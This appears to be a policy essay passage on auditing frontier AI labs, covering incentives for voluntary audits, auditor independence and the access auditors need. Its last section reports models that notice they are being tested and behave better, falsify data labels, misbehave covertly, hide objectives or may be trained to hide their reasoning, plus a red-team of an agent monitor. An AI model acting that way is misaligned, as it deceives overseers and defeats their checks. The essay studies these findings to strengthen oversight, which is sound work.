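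Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its safety level to the size of its lead divided by the enmity level, e, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead with full enmity runs a 70% risk of disaster. In the example with five teams, the overall risk rises from 60% to about 67%. An audit report that revealed how close the labs' capabilities are could therefore do harm, while a report on safeguards alone might not. The model doesn't include an auditor who could check each team's safety level, so it doesn't show how much such checks would help.

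The model also assumes a single race with one winner and no customers, courts or regulators. Askell and colleagues doubt that being first is always so valuable. A company that arrives later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to settle. The race may also have no end, which should make cooperation easier because labs that deal with each other repeatedly can punish one that cheats. Very fast progress would weaken this effect by making the race more like a one-time contest. Speed matters in the drug industry too, but there is no visible race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

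They identify five things that help rivals cooperate, and each has a counterpart in the game with five labs. The first is trust, which is the probability p that rivals accept. Cooperation is also easier when the gain if everybody accepts (3 in this game) is large, the loss from accepting alone (4) is small, and the payoff from refusing while the other four accept (4) is small. Finally, the labs get 0 if nobody accepts, and a lower payoff would give them more reason to avoid that outcome. A penalty for refusing reduces the last two payoffs, while a promise from rivals affects only p.

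Askell and colleagues warn that companies may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping its word. Audits have an advantage over most safety agreements in this respect, because outsiders can tell fairly easily that a lab has no auditor, while they would struggle to tell that it had cut its safety testing by a third.

### Why the safest lab might volunteer

So far, a lab has gained little from being audited when its rivals are not. Yet two papers from 1981 imply that the safest lab would volunteer for an audit and the others would then feel forced to follow.

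Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and can't lie about it, but can leave the label blank or write "at least six". A sensible buyer who reads "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes a blank label to mean an empty box. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number.

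In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't falsify them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", treating whatever he withholds as bad news, so his best strategy is to withhold nothing.

Suppose five labs have true safety grades from 1 to 5, and customers pay each lab according to the grade they expect. If no lab has an audit, customers expect the average, 3. The best lab can raise that to 5 by accepting a free audit, so it does. Customers now know that the remaining labs average 2.5, so the lab with grade 4 volunteers as well. The labs with grades 3 and 2 follow for the same reason. Only the worst lab has no reason to volunteer, and customers can infer its grade because it is the only lab without an audit. Economists call this process unravelling, and it happens without any law or penalty.

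If this is right, being the only audited lab is an advantage. The five-lab game can include this by reversing one sign, so that an audited lab gains 3 times the share of its rivals that are unaudited, because customers move to it from them. With the private benefit back at 2 and no penalty, the first lab to be audited gains 2, the second gains 1.25 and the third gains 0.5, but a fourth would lose 0.25. Going first is now the best position, though only three of the five labs accept an audit.

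Something similar happened in Britain, where small private companies that had been legally required to have a financial audit could choose from 2004 whether to have one. *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) used the change to separate the value of an audit from the value of volunteering for one, in a sample of 5,139 of these companies. About 67% kept their audits, and their credit ratings improved even though they had been audited all along. The other 33% stopped, and their ratings fell. According to *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, Lennox's summary for Singapore's institute of accountants (ISCA), the companies that stopped had also been paying less for their audits, an average of £4,270 against £5,680, and size did not explain the difference.

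This is good evidence that lenders notice who volunteers. It also shows a drawback of mandatory audits, because when every firm must have one, lenders can't tell which firms would have chosen to. But a third of the firms still opted out, even though they had cheap audits, settled accounting standards and lenders whose job involved reading ratings, none of which AI labs have.

### When silence costs a lab little

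Unravelling depends on several conditions. The first to fail for AI labs is that proof must be cheap. On the scale of grades above, if an audit costs 1.2, the labs with grades 5 and 4 still volunteer. The lab with grade 3 doesn't, because customers already expect a grade of 2 from an unaudited lab, so an audit would raise its price by only 1. If an audit costs more than 2, even the best lab doesn't volunteer. Dranove and Jin trace this result to earlier work by Jovanovic and others. Jovanovic also showed that if cost is the only reason some sellers don't disclose, forcing everyone to disclose wastes money. But that conclusion covers only buyers and sellers, and a stolen AI model can harm other people too.

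Grossman argued that when a quality is too expensive to verify, the seller can offer a warranty against failures that anyone can observe, and buyers will distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A lab could offer such a warranty for ordinary software faults, but it can't credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

Unravelling also requires customers to know that a silent lab could have published an audit. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect the firm's share price but not its future earnings. One of his answers is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. As a rough example, suppose again that audits are free, but customers believe there is an even chance that a given lab couldn't have found an auditor. Labs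 with a grade of 3 or higher still volunteer if they can, but customers now value a silent lab at about 2.6, which is more than twice the worst lab's true grade.

Until recently, refusing a full audit revealed nothing about a lab, because nobody was performing them. Several organisations have now begun work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, so having no outside reviewer at all is harder to excuse.

Customers must also be able to compare what different labs reveal. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can take in only a few facts about a product, so the salesman presents the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. A lab with many models and possible audit subjects can do the same by inviting an auditor to examine its best-defended system. If each lab chooses a different subject, customers can't rank the labs or tell what it means when another lab has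 no audit. Hotz and Xiao (2009) showed that even when the evidence is free and comparable, competing firms may keep quiet about quality if customers also care about other features, because better information can start a price war.

Finally, the audience has to infer bad news from silence, and people seem to do this poorly. Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015) with 212 students at New York University. In each round, one student saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. A second student then guessed the number. The second student earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more when the guess was high. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should report it.

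Senders with a 4 or a 5 reported it almost every time, and those with a 3 did so in 89% of cases, but those with a 2 did so in only 41%. When a sender stayed silent, the true number averaged 1.58 while the guesses averaged 2.02, so a sender with a 2 lost nothing by staying silent. The players did not learn to correct this over 45 rounds because nobody told them the hidden numbers afterwards. In a further experiment, full feedback moved the players towards complete disclosure.

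The experiment only partly contradicts the theory, because the senders who stood in for the best labs did volunteer their numbers. Those who stood in for the worst labs benefited from staying silent. Jin and colleagues found that guesses improved when players learned how often earlier senders had reported each number. A restaurant inspector could publish similar figures, because inspectors know the grades that restaurants hide. Nobody knows the grades of AI labs that stay silent, and only an audit could reveal them.

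Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades online. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that restaurants posted a grade after only 58% of inspections. Among those with an A, the better restaurants posted less often than the weaker ones. The paper suggests that the best restaurants stayed silent to set themselves apart from places that needed a certificate. A lab with an excellent reputation might stay silent for the same reason, though Anthropic, which relies on its reputation for safety, has done the opposite.

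A lab may also be unsure what its audience wants to hear, which *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives as a reason for saying nothing. If an auditor reports that a lab held back a model for two months over safety doubts, a regulator will probably be pleased, but an investor may not be. Dranove and Jin note that a seller with good results may keep them private for fear of having to publish worse ones later. They add that a seller already at full capacity gains little from proving its quality, which would apply to any lab without the computing power to serve more customers.

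### Which game are the labs playing?

Nobody has measured what a lab gains or loses by being audited alone. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) presents a framework for simulating how labs and evaluators behave. One of the cases it lists is about how well audits enforce voluntary safety commitments when a lab can overpromise, underpromise or credibly commit. The paper describes how to set up this simulation but does not run it.

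The labs' public positions are also consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. OpenAI and Anthropic supported compulsory audits in Illinois, as labs in a prisoner's dilemma would, because each gains 3 if a law binds everyone. Labs in an assurance game would support such a law too, because it would assure each of them that its rivals will also be audited. The games differ in what a lab does once its rivals have voluntarily accepted audits. It accepts one too in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it stays out and still enjoys the benefits.

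In about the only relevant case, OpenAI followed Anthropic's pledge with a less demanding version. A player in an assurance game might also follow another's lead, but a game in which labs can only accept or refuse an audit doesn't allow for a weaker one. The terms of both arrangements seem intended to reduce particular risks and burdens. Redactions limit leaks, a list of approved employees limits what an assessor might discover by accident, and fixed end dates limit the demands on staff. In practice, the disadvantages of going first may lead labs to weaken audits more often than to refuse them.

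Labs also differ in how much they would gain or lose by being audited alone. In the original game, a lone audit is worthwhile for any lab whose private benefit is above 6. Anthropic may well be such a lab, because it relies heavily on trust to sell its products and recruits people who care about safety. If so, its willingness to go first would be weak evidence that Google or Meta could do the same without losing out, and they could keep refusing for sound commercial reasons.

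Audits that are good for the public might still hurt the labs as a group. Dranove and Jin explain that every cigarette maker kept quiet about the long-term harm of smoking, even those whose cigarettes were less harmful, because disclosure would have reduced demand for the whole industry. An audit that found that no lab could reliably protect its weights, or control its own agents, might similarly reduce demand for AI. In the game, the shared benefit of 1 would become a shared loss of 1, and five audits would leave each lab with −7. The labs would then have no dilemma, because they would all prefer silence, and only the public would lose by it. Some labs have publicly asked for compulsory audits, so probably not all of them see it this way.

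### "Our rivals would not follow"

A lab can give this reason honestly. In the assurance game, a lab is right to refuse when too few rivals are likely to accept. But it may misjudge its rivals. If each of the five labs thinks its rivals are only 50% likely to accept, all five refuse, although each would have accepted had it known the others were willing. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting such beliefs, since companies may think their interests conflict more than they do.

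But rivals do sometimes follow, even when the news is bad. Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, recount that after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans, other banks made similar announcements. Waste companies did the same after one of them, Chambers Development, took a write-off. The firms were trying to influence how the financial markets valued them. Investors presumably knew that other banks had made similar loans, and would have wondered about any bank that said nothing. If an auditor found a fault at one lab that others were likely to share, customers could ask the other labs whether they had it too.

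The excuse also applies to only some of the costs. Rivals' behaviour affects how much a delay hurts and how bad a published fault looks by comparison, but it has little effect on staff time or the risk that a report will end up in court. In the original game, an audit costs a lab 4 and returns 3, so the lab would refuse even after all four rivals had accepted, and it would be wrong to give their behaviour as the reason.

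One way to test whether a lab is sincere when it says it would accept audits if the others did is to offer it a contract that requires an audit only if all five labs sign. A sincere lab has no reason to refuse, because it can't end up being audited alone and it gains 3 if the contract takes effect. It can't free ride by refusing either, since the contract binds nobody without its signature. A lab that refuses must expect to lose from audits even when every lab has them.

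Any one lab can block this contract, so a lab could sign it while confidently hoping that another will block it. A contract that takes effect with four signatures is harder to block, and each of the four signers would still gain 1.25. But the lab that stayed out would gain 4, so refusing to sign would no longer prove that a lab had something to hide, since it might only want to benefit from the others' audits without being audited itself.

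## Can an auditor be independent of the lab that pays or admits it?

An auditor can probably be independent enough to be useful, but not if the lab chooses it, pays it and can dismiss it, and nobody checks its work. A contract binding all five leading labs to accept audits would achieve little if each lab could hire the most lenient auditor it could find. The best evidence comes from India, where *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors of polluting factories became much more honest once someone other than the factory assigned them, paid them and checked their readings. No AI lab is known to have such an arrangement. METR refuses money from labs but can work only inside labs that admit it, and Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it.

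### How an auditor comes to depend on a lab

If a lab chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor knows it could lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report. This can affect the results even if nobody offers a bribe. Labs will tend to hire auditors they expect to be lenient, so strict auditors will get less work, and after some years most of the auditors still in business could be lenient while sincerely thinking they are fair.

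Credit ratings had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that packaged mortgages into bonds could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and then pay only the agency whose rating it used, so a strict agency could do the analysis and earn very little. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge upfront, which reduced the penalty for an unwelcome opinion, but banks could still choose which agencies to ask.

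An auditor can also depend on a client for other work. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the American energy company that hid large debts from investors and collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services, so Andersen risked losing much more than the audit fee if it upset Enron's managers. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was one of the biggest clients of its Houston office, and the partners there had far more to lose than the firm did. Whether an auditor is financially independent of a lab therefore depends on how much the people who sign the report would lose if the lab left, as well as how much their firm would lose.

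An auditor that takes no money from a lab still depends on it if the auditor needs the lab's permission to work. There are only a few frontier labs to study, so an evaluator that lost access to one could lose a large part of its research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. They reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but it is little evidence of how a lab would use a veto on a really damaging one, because readers never see the reviews that labs veto.

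Friendships and career hopes can also compromise an auditor's independence. Few people know how to assess a frontier model, and many of them have worked at a lab, have friends at one or might like a job there. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, changing who pays the auditor might not help much. The experiment in India partly tested whether it would.

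### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

The court had added safeguards that would look sensible in a proposal for auditing AI labs. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking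 all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system and left the other 240 under the old rules. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fund also rewarded accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

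Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories broke the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors presumably favored readings just under the limit because very low ones would have attracted more attention.

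Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old rules and about 5% under the new system. The drop came from the terms of the job rather than from better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one.

The factories under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The estimate is a little fragile because a few factories under the old rules had extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

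The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% when a factory exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore changed the behaviour of factories that risked severe penalties. An honest audit of an AI lab might also change very little if a lab faces no consequences for doing badly.

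The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If a fund pays a fixed fee but factories still choose their auditors, they can keep choosing lenient ones. If auditors earn more but nobody repeats their readings, they can keep the extra money or share it with the factory. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, since reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus started.

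The new system did not increase participation. In both groups, around 30% of factories submitted no audit in a given year, although they could be closed for it. Two years may also be too short to judge the system, because the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they check. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of about $1,300 per factory and a benefit of $7,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

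The experiment is good evidence that financial incentives can corrupt auditors and that better incentives can largely fix this. It is weaker evidence about the effect of friendship, because an auditor who spent three days a year at a factory had little chance to grow close to its managers. An evaluator embedded in a lab may have lunch with its engineers every day.

### Who pays METR and its peers?

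METR relies on donations and turns down any that employees of frontier labs make or direct. Its supporters include individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, METR's joint project with the research organisation RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR.

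In this respect METR is more independent than an ordinary financial auditor, whose client pays for the audit. Labs still give it a lot of free model use, and Anthropic has supplied six METR employees with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment arguably makes the METR team operationally dependent, though it is hard to see how else the team could safely read the company's secrets.

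According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead a team that tests Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government instead, but said that neither source existed yet.

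Accenture is therefore Anthropic's customer as well as its evaluator. It could easily survive without Anthropic's money, but Andersen could have survived without Enron's. A team that exists to evaluate Anthropic would also have much more to lose than Accenture as a whole. But Accenture can hire far more people than METR, and it probably has fewer friends at the labs.

It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo Research, Transluce or Goodfire, the three groups in its pilot besides METR. If a lab paid Apollo for audits and also bought the monitoring products Apollo plans to build, Apollo's position would resemble Andersen's.

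Relying on donations carries its own risk because few donors fund this field. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in October 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Epoch isn't an auditor, but an evaluator with one very large donor would have reason to worry about what that donor and the donor's friends think of its reports.

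### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator, SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges found Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors absurd, because they work for the government and can get bankers sent to prison, while METR's staff know that Anthropic can make them leave.

Gyges's argument about personal ties starts from METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR has also disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks under the rules accountants follow, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, and challenges it to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

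Gyges also objects to METR's small staff. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges believes few of METR's work directly on evaluations. Gyges also argues that free model use is a form of payment, because labs' main product is the use of their models, sold in units called tokens. METR's allowance might otherwise cost it millions of dollars.

The more complicated argument about METR's donors starts with Open Philanthropy, which funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges adds that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits that there is no proof.

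The available grant record supports only part of this. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* reproduces an entry for a gift of $10 million over three years from Open Philanthropy to RAND for Canary, dated September 2025. METR was RAND's partner in Canary and could well have received some of the money, but the entry doesn't mention it. METR's public list of supporters, which is incomplete, doesn't name Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called.

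The bank comparison is the easiest part of what Gyges criticises to refute, and METR's best defence is that Amodei made it. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that its priority was to develop the science of evaluations and that it did not need to be an auditor to succeed. Gyges blames METR for not correcting Amodei, which seems fair, but an evaluator with no power over a lab can still publish what it discovers.

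METR's record also suggests that its friendships have not stopped it from criticising labs. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues judged that Anthropic's report was not enough to confidently rule out dangerous behaviour by its models, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. That same month, according to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody knows what a more distant reviewer would have found, or whether friendship led METR's staff to soften any of their criticism.

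The OpenAI test is also a partial answer to the complaint about staffing. Two people can show that an alarm fails to go off, but showing that every alarm in a large company works would take many more. METR's size therefore limits how far it can reassure the public more than it limits its ability to find faults.

Gyges has a good point that the free tokens METR gets from labs are partly a payment, because METR uses some of them for its own research and engineering and would otherwise have to buy them. Tokens used only to test a lab's models would be like the ledgers that a company hands to its accountant, which are not a payment. METR could buy the tokens for its own work at the normal price, or at least publish how much the free ones are worth.

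Gyges exaggerates in claiming that societies mostly reserve self-regulation for the entertainment industry, as with film ratings. American stockbrokers, for example, belong to an industry body that writes and enforces many of their rules. But a government agency oversees that body, and brokers generally can't opt out of it, so the example supports Gyges's complaint that Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary.

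Gyges seems right that METR can't do a bank supervisor's job and that accountants' rules might well disqualify it. It doesn't follow that METR's work at Anthropic is useless, or that Anthropic invited it in to avoid real oversight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that any auditor passes a safe lab 95% of the time. A strict auditor passes an unsafe lab 20% of the time, and a friendly one 60%. A pass then raises the chance that the lab is safe from 50% to 83% if the auditor is strict, but only to 61% if it is friendly. A fail raises the chance that the lab is unsafe to 94% with the strict auditor and 89% with the friendly one. Concerns about METR's ties are therefore a reason to discount its reassurances much more than its criticisms.

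### What the remedies would fix and cost

Random assignment would stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor and remove auditors' incentive to seem lenient, but it requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while perhaps only a handful of auditors could test whether a lab's models deceive people. A draw among all AI evaluators might assign a biosecurity specialist to inspect a computer cluster.

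An outside body could instead choose each lab's auditor from the few with the right skills, which would keep most of the benefit. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need a lot of time to learn about a client, as they surely would at a lab. But the lab would have to show its secrets to people it did not choose, and it could refuse unless a law required it to.

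A pooled fund would stop an auditor's pay from depending on what it reports. If five labs each paid $20 million a year into a fund (another invented number), an outside body could spend $100 million on audits, and an auditor who upset one lab would not lose its fee. But the labs together would still provide all the money, and they could cut their contributions if they found the audits too harsh. A voluntary fund would also let a lab free ride on its rivals' contributions. Whoever pays, the fee must also be high enough to fund an honest audit, and in Gujarat the going rate was too low.

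After Enron, the United States still let companies pay their own auditors. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and put auditors of public companies under a new board that can investigate and fine them. METR would lose nothing under a similar restriction, but Accenture might have to give up other business with Anthropic or stop evaluating it. If Accenture kept the other business, Anthropic would lose its largest potential source of evaluators.

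*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a narrower conflict, in which a firm helps design a lab's safety controls and then judges whether they work. Banning that combination would have much smaller drawbacks, and it is hard to think of a good argument against it.

Rotating auditors is meant to keep friendship with a client from softening their judgement. Gujarat limited auditors to three years with the same client, but false reporting was still widespread, presumably because the next auditor also wanted to please its clients. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the partners who lead an audit to change every five years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, had argued for changing firms too, but Congress did not require it.

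A new auditing organisation might need months to understand how an AI lab trains its models, and every change of organisation would give another set of outsiders access to the lab's secrets. Keeping the organisation but rotating its individual evaluators would reduce both problems. Embedded evaluators probably need rotation more than accountants do, because they spend so much time with the people they assess.

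To deal with auditors who hope for a job at the lab, a lab could promise not to hire anyone who had assessed it in, say, the previous two years. This would make auditing a less attractive career, and audit organizations would probably have to offer higher salaries, but the rule seems worth the expense. Forbidding audit organizations to hire from labs would be a mistake, because people who have trained frontier models know where to look for problems, and there are too few of them to exclude them all. Audit organizations could hire them, require them to sell any shares in AI labs, and keep them off audits of their former employer for a few years.

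Re-checks may be the most valuable remedy, because they can catch a biased auditor whatever the cause of the bias. A second team could re-run a fifth of the tests, chosen at random, and read the same logs. It would need the same access as the first team, because redactions like those in METR's November report would leave it with too little to check. Giving a second team that access would increase the risk of leaks.

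It would also work less well than in Gujarat. Someone else can repeat a pollution reading a week later, but two honest experts can read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A second team could reliably catch invented test results, but an auditor accused of being too generous could always call it a difference of opinion. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy would be even harder, because the right answer might not be known for years.

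Desai favours accreditation, backed by minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of auditors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably benefit from such rules, but they would address a real gap. The White House Accord calls for outside assessors without defining who qualifies or what independence requires, so two labs could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

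Accreditation alone would probably do little about conflicts of interest. Gujarat's auditors had certificates and degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, but many of them still filed false readings. The threat of losing a licence deters misconduct only if somebody checks the auditor's work and is willing to revoke the licence. Accreditation paperwork could also drive out small research groups and leave the market to large firms that know more about auditing than about how models misbehave.

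None of these remedies would prevent a lab from ending an auditor's access. A fixed-term contract would help, especially if the lab had to publish its reasons for ending it early. American public companies must announce when they dismiss their auditor and disclose any recent disagreements with it. A lab could adopt the same rule without waiting for a law or a pooled fund, and its auditor would have less to fear from writing a harsh report.

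## How much access does an auditor need?

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Anyone with an ordinary account can test whether a chatbot refuses to write phishing emails. To find out whether the lab ignored a warning about that chatbot, an auditor needs to read incident logs and question staff. Without that access, even an auditor whom the lab can't dismiss will learn little. Labs have good reasons to guard some of this material, and secure rooms, restricted software and confidentiality contracts can already protect most of it, though each also limits what the auditor can learn. Cryptographic proofs could expose less, but for the largest models they are still too slow or prove too little.

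### The case against testing only from outside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the argument that most later proposals build on. An auditor with black-box access can only send a system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers the network computes while handling a request) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the lab built and uses the system, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

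Black-box tests can find failures but can't show that there are none, because nobody can try every input. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor could run thousands of chats in which the user mentions being conservative or liberal, see no difference in the answers, and still miss the chat that would have shown one. With white-box access, the auditor could look for any trace of the user's politics in the activations. If there were none, the model would have nothing to base its pandering on. (This would be stronger evidence but not proof, since a better search might find a trace.)

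Casper and colleagues also point out that many attacks that don't use a model's internals are indirect versions of attacks that do. Researchers designed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the internals of an openly available model, then tried them on the closed ones. Several of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, but their arguments can be judged on their merits.

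*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access, and its results apply to the system as people will use it. This is compatible with Casper's argument, because access can be enough for an informative audit but not for a rigorous one.

### What each kind of access can check

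An auditor with only the public product can check claims about ordinary use, such as a claim that a hiring tool scores two groups of applicants alike. Deeper access might not help much here. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with different degrees of bias and simulated auditors trying to measure the bias. The auditors gained more from extra queries and computing power than from seeing the classifiers' internals. Each classifier took only five inputs, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot. Still, a regulator worried about discrimination might do well to ask for more queries before weights.

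Auditors who test only the public product can't measure what a model could do if it didn't refuse. If a lab claims that its model couldn't help a novice make a biological weapon even if every filter failed, the auditor needs a version without filters or refusal training. Testing that version also shows what a thief would get by stealing the weights.

A model may also behave well only because it has noticed the test. To check whether it behaves equally well at other times, an auditor needs to see its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two of them with this reasoning visible. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples Astra wrote that it might be in a test, which an auditor without access to the reasoning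 would have missed. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Models don't always write down their suspicion that they are being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research and AVERI, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of testing in the written reasoning of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 0.8%, while a study of the activations found unwritten awareness at 6.5%. Awareness also changes behaviour. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of an earlier model, o3. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed its thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. An auditor who can only read the reasoning couldn't run this experiment.

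It is less clear how far inside a model an auditor needs to see. Goyal and colleagues also tried to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, but further layers added little. More access sometimes didn't help at all with kinds of lies the detector had not been trained on. Internal access mattered most in a test for cheating, in which a developer might secretly report a model's answer to a different question. This suggests that auditors need to see more of the model's internals when they trust the lab less.

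If a lab claims that it has removed a dangerous ability rather than taught the model to hide it, the auditor has to try to bring the ability back by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. The auditor must be able to change the weights to do this, but doesn't need to take a copy of them away. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Goyal and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams were looking for a model's hidden objective, and a team with the weights and training data found it while a team that could only query the model did not.

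Even full access to the finished model won't reveal everything that happened during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives the example of a lab that sees alarming reasoning during training and responds by training on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after enough repetitions it is hard to distinguish from teaching the model to hide its thoughts, and the final model's reasoning could look clean either way. To check a lab's claim that it did not train away warning signs, an auditor needs intermediate versions of the model, the training data, and a record of what staff saw and how they responded.

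Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and nobody knows how much of this sort of correction is too much. Apollo itself also intends to offer assessments during training. One practical argument for them is that they can run while the model trains, so they shouldn't delay a release the way tests of the final model do.

Finally, some claims are about what a lab's staff did. A lab might claim that whenever its monitors caught a model misbehaving, someone investigated within a day. An auditor can't check this from the model's weights. The auditor needs the incident log, the messages staff sent at the time, and interviews with the people who were supposed to respond, because they may not have followed the written procedure.

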